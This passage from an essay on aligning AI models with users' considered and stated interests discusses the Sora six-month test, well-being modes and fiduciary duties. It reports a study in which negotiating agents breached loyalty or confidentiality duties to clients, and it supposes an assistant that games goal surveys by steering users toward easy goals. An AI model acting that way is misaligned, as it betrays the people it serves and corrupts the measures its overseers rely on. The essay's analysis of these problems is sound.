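Few people answer surveys, so a company would also want to predict what everyone else would have said. But *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) reports that makers of recommendation software widely abandoned systems based on users' own ratings, because ratings predicted behaviour less well. That is a poor reason to abandon them if the aim is to serve users. The manager, for example, wants to change her behaviour, so an accurate record of that goal should predict her current behaviour badly.

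A better test is whether the predictions match what people say when they have had time to think. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) calls the target "considered preferences", which are close to reflective preferences but also assume better options and enough self-control. A company could train its predictions mainly on choices people made calmly, such as the quiet hours the teacher sets on a Sunday afternoon, and less on the messages he sends at twenty to one. In the two-selves model of a user, this means learning from the deliberate self.

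Without training of this kind, users have to steer the system themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) examines how the deliberate self could do this when an algorithm offers whatever produces the most engagement. Suppose the teacher stays for eight exchanges with a teasing assistant and four with a calmer one. To get the algorithm to favor the calmer one, he would have to keep turning the teasing one away more than half the time. It would be much easier for him if the company asked which he preferred.

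### The six-month test for Sora

When OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos, in September 2025, it promised to test later whether users felt the app had improved their lives. AP (2026) describes the app as an attempt to win some of the attention, and potentially the advertising money, that goes to short videos on TikTok and Instagram. In his launch post, *Sora 2*, Sam Altman wrote that most users, looking back over six months, should feel their lives were better than they would have been without the app. If they didn't, he wrote, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if those failed, it would close the service.

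Altman also said that Sora should help people achieve their long-term goals, such as getting fit or seeing more of their friends. He added that if someone "truly" wanted to "doom scroll and be angry", the app would help with that too. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI planned to "periodically poll users on their wellbeing".

The promise was unusually demanding because the question was about people's lives rather than the videos, six months is long enough for novelty to wear off, and OpenAI named a consequence for failure. But people can only guess what their lives would have been like without the app. The result also depends on who counts as a user. Suppose 1,000 people join and half of them leave within six months. If 60% of those who remain say their lives are better, the app passes, even though they are only 30% of the people who joined. OpenAI would have needed to survey those who left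 as well, and ideally to compare everyone who joined with people who had to wait for access.

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing Sora, about a week before the app's earliest users could look back on six months of use. The app shut down on 26 April. In an explanation quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), OpenAI said that it needed to focus and that demand for computing was growing. OpenAI did not mention the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the number of users had fallen from about a million to 500,000.

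OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any results from its polls of users, so nobody outside the company knows whether Sora was passing the six-month test. Sora's closure is therefore no evidence that OpenAI would shut down a popular product for failing it. The principles in OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (February 2026) include creativity and user control but not the test. Altman made the promise only for Sora, though OpenAI could put the same question to a sample of ChatGPT's users.

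### Training for well-being directly

A company could also train the assistant to improve people's lives without relying on the goals they state. *Position* comes close to this when it proposes that every provider offer at least one widely available mode optimized for long-term well-being. In practice, the proposal overlaps with the design based on stated interests, because users would opt in and the model would refer to their goals when it disagreed with them.

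The paper's approach differs most from one based only on stated interests when the user hasn't stated any. The paper proposes that the assistant watch for patterns across a conversation, such as repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep or reliance on it for ordinary decisions. The assistant would then point out the pattern and ask whether the user wanted a different mode, before suggesting anything stronger. That could help the teacher, because he has never set a limit and an assistant that acted only on stated interests would let him talk until one in the morning.

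It might help the manager less. The paper treats immediate preference as a reasonable target for productivity tasks such as coding and summarising, and replying to a supplier looks like one of those tasks. The paper also covers self-improvement, but only the manager's stated goal shows that this email relates to it.

Some critics think long-term outcomes are too noisy and private to measure. The paper replies that companies already train on engagement, which can also change people's lives without anyone auditing the effects. To avoid paternalism, it would let users choose the mode and reverse their choice, though it concedes that labels and defaults can still steer them. It also argues that features like break reminders are not enough, because they will keep conflicting with a model trained to win approval. That seems plausible, but nobody has compared a well-being mode with an ordinary model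 that has good reminders.

Someone also has to define well-being, which is a harder problem. The paper suggests established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, for studies of whole groups. On that scale, the teacher who stays up to research his novel might score higher than before, while a measure of sleep would show him getting worse. If the assistant is designed around his stated interests, he decides for himself whether he is better off.

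### A duty of loyalty

The third approach is to make the company a fiduciary, as a lawyer is, so that users have a legal claim against it if it is disloyal. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) applies this idea to conversational agents and proposes designing them as "digital fiduciaries".

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) starts from agency law, the rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. It describes a hypothetical shopping agent with hidden instructions to favour certain sellers even when a lower price is available. This agent isn't working entirely for the shopper, who loses part of the benefit of using it, and agency law treats that loss as a harm. The same reasoning could apply if the maker of the manager's email program secretly told the model to write a full draft every time and so kept it from honouring her goal.

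A duty of loyalty doesn't specify what the user's interests are. Lawyers learn their clients' interests by asking, and an assistant would have to do the same, so the duty works better as an addition to stated interests than as a replacement for them. It adds an obligation that still holds when the company would make more money by ignoring it.

The table compares how the three approaches might handle some of the cases in this report.

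| Case | Stated interests | Training for well-being | Duty of loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager asks for a draft despite her goal | Reminds her, then does as she chooses | May treat it as an ordinary work task | Reminds her, then does as she chooses |
| The teacher has set no limit and talks until one | Says nothing | Points out the pattern and asks about it | Depends on how the law defines his interests |
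| The teacher has said never to mention the time | Complies | May raise it once, then lets him overrule it | Complies, perhaps after one warning |
| The manager no longer needs her paid plan | Tells her if she has asked to save money | Unclear | Tells her |

Current models would often break such a duty even without a commercial motive. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested AI agents that negotiated refunds, bills and deposits for simulated clients, and checked them against five duties from agency law, including loyalty and confidentiality. The agents breached at least one duty in 48% of the agreements they reached, and the rate ranged from 18% to 96% across models. The tasks were feasible, since simple rule-based programs completed 92% of them faithfully. Liu tried to fix the problem on one model, but neither better instructions nor a check written in code helped much. Bargaining is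 very different from advising someone on their habits, but the result suggests that a duty of loyalty would have to cover incompetence as well as commercial motives.

#### Objections to "information fiduciaries"

Lawyers have argued about a similar idea for years. The law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating companies that hold people's personal data as "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019).

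One objection is that the directors of an American company already owe a duty to its shareholders, who may want users to stay online longer. Defenders reply that directors have to obey the law, so a statute could put users first. That answers the objection only if the statute makes that priority clear.

Khan and Pozen also doubt the comparison with doctors. A doctor may be tempted to order an unnecessary test, but a company funded by advertising makes its money from use itself. A strict duty of loyalty would threaten its whole business, and a duty mild enough to avoid that wouldn't protect users much. This problem is serious for an assistant with ads but less so for one with a flat price, where the company can often afford to have the assistant suggest that a user log off and go to bed.

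They also worried that the idea would distract from stronger measures, such as restricting the business model or breaking up dominant companies. That is a political judgment, and a legislature could in principle adopt the idea along with stronger measures.

A court would also struggle to decide what was in the "best interests" of a billion different people. Stated interests would make its job easier, because it could check whether the manager had recorded a goal and whether the assistant had ignored it, without deciding whether she should write her own emails.

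### When stated interests are a poor guide

#### Uninformed goals

The manager may not know how good her emails already are, or how much practice it would take to improve them. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that people may also misreport their preferences, and that the wording of a question can sway their answers.

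The phone experiment shows how much the way people are asked can affect what they choose. Beforehand, nearly a quarter of participants expressed interest in limiting their apps, but 89% of those with the tool set limits after the surveys guided them through it. Perhaps the guidance helped people act on an existing wish to cut back, since more than half thought they used their phones too much. It may also have led some people to set limits they hadn't wanted. Many kept their limits for weeks, which favours the first explanation.

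An assistant could reduce the problem by giving people information before it asks what they want. The manager could write one awkward email alone, see how long it takes and show it to a colleague before she commits to two a week. This doesn't help someone like the teacher if it has never occurred to him that he has a problem. An assistant could at least ask everyone once whether they want any limits, and accept "no" as an answer.

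#### Outdated goals

If the manager moves to a job where she rarely writes to suppliers, her goal may no longer matter to her. The assistant can't tell from her requests whether it still matters. If she asks for ten drafts in a row, she may have given up on the goal, or she may still have the problem that led her to set it.

The assistant has to ask the user whether she still has the goal, preferably on a quiet afternoon and not when a supplier is waiting. It can do this on the review date in her record. If she ignores the question twice, the assistant should probably let the goal lapse, because reminders based on something she said a year ago would soon become nagging.

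#### Goals that the assistant has shaped

An assistant that talks to someone every day can influence the goals it is supposed to serve. *Solutions to preference manipulation* describes this problem in recommendation software, where it becomes hard to tell over time whether the system has learned what its users want, the users have changed on their own, or the system has trained them to behave in ways that raise its score.

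If a company rewards its assistant when users say in a delayed survey that they have met their goals, the assistant can still score well by steering them towards easy goals. For example, a user's goal might gradually change from "write without help" to "spend less effort on email", which the assistant can meet every day by writing the drafts.

A company could guard against this by keeping the manager's original words, asking for her goal before suggesting any, and judging the assistant by both her old goal and her new one. It could also have some randomly chosen users set and review their goals on a plain form, without discussing them with the assistant. If goals drifted towards heavier use only among users who did discuss them with the assistant, the assistant would probably be the cause. But people can change their minds for good reasons during a conversation, and no experiment can show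 which of the manager's goals is really hers.

#### Goals that cost the company money

Using the earlier invented figures for an assistant with ads, the company would lose $1.50 a month if the manager halved her use and $12 a month if the teacher cut his from 60 messages a day to 20. Users might be willing to make up some of the lost revenue. People in the phone experiment would have given up $4.20 for three weeks of limits, or about $6 a month, which would cover the loss from the manager but only half the loss from the teacher. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the tool in the experiment covered several popular apps at once, and phones now come with free limits.

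A company is therefore likely to honour the goals that cost it least. It may readily offer quiet hours that anyone can dismiss, but be slower to offer a setting such as "tell me when I no longer need to pay for this". It can also easily abandon an expensive promise that nobody can check. Altman's test for Sora had no published method and no outside judge, so OpenAI could close the app without anyone learning the test's result.

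Promises about stated goals would be easier to check. A company could publish how many people set goals, how often the assistant acted on those goals when a request conflicted with them, and what share of users were glad months later that it had. Outsiders could check the second figure themselves by opening accounts, recording a goal like the manager's, and pasting in supplier emails for a few weeks.
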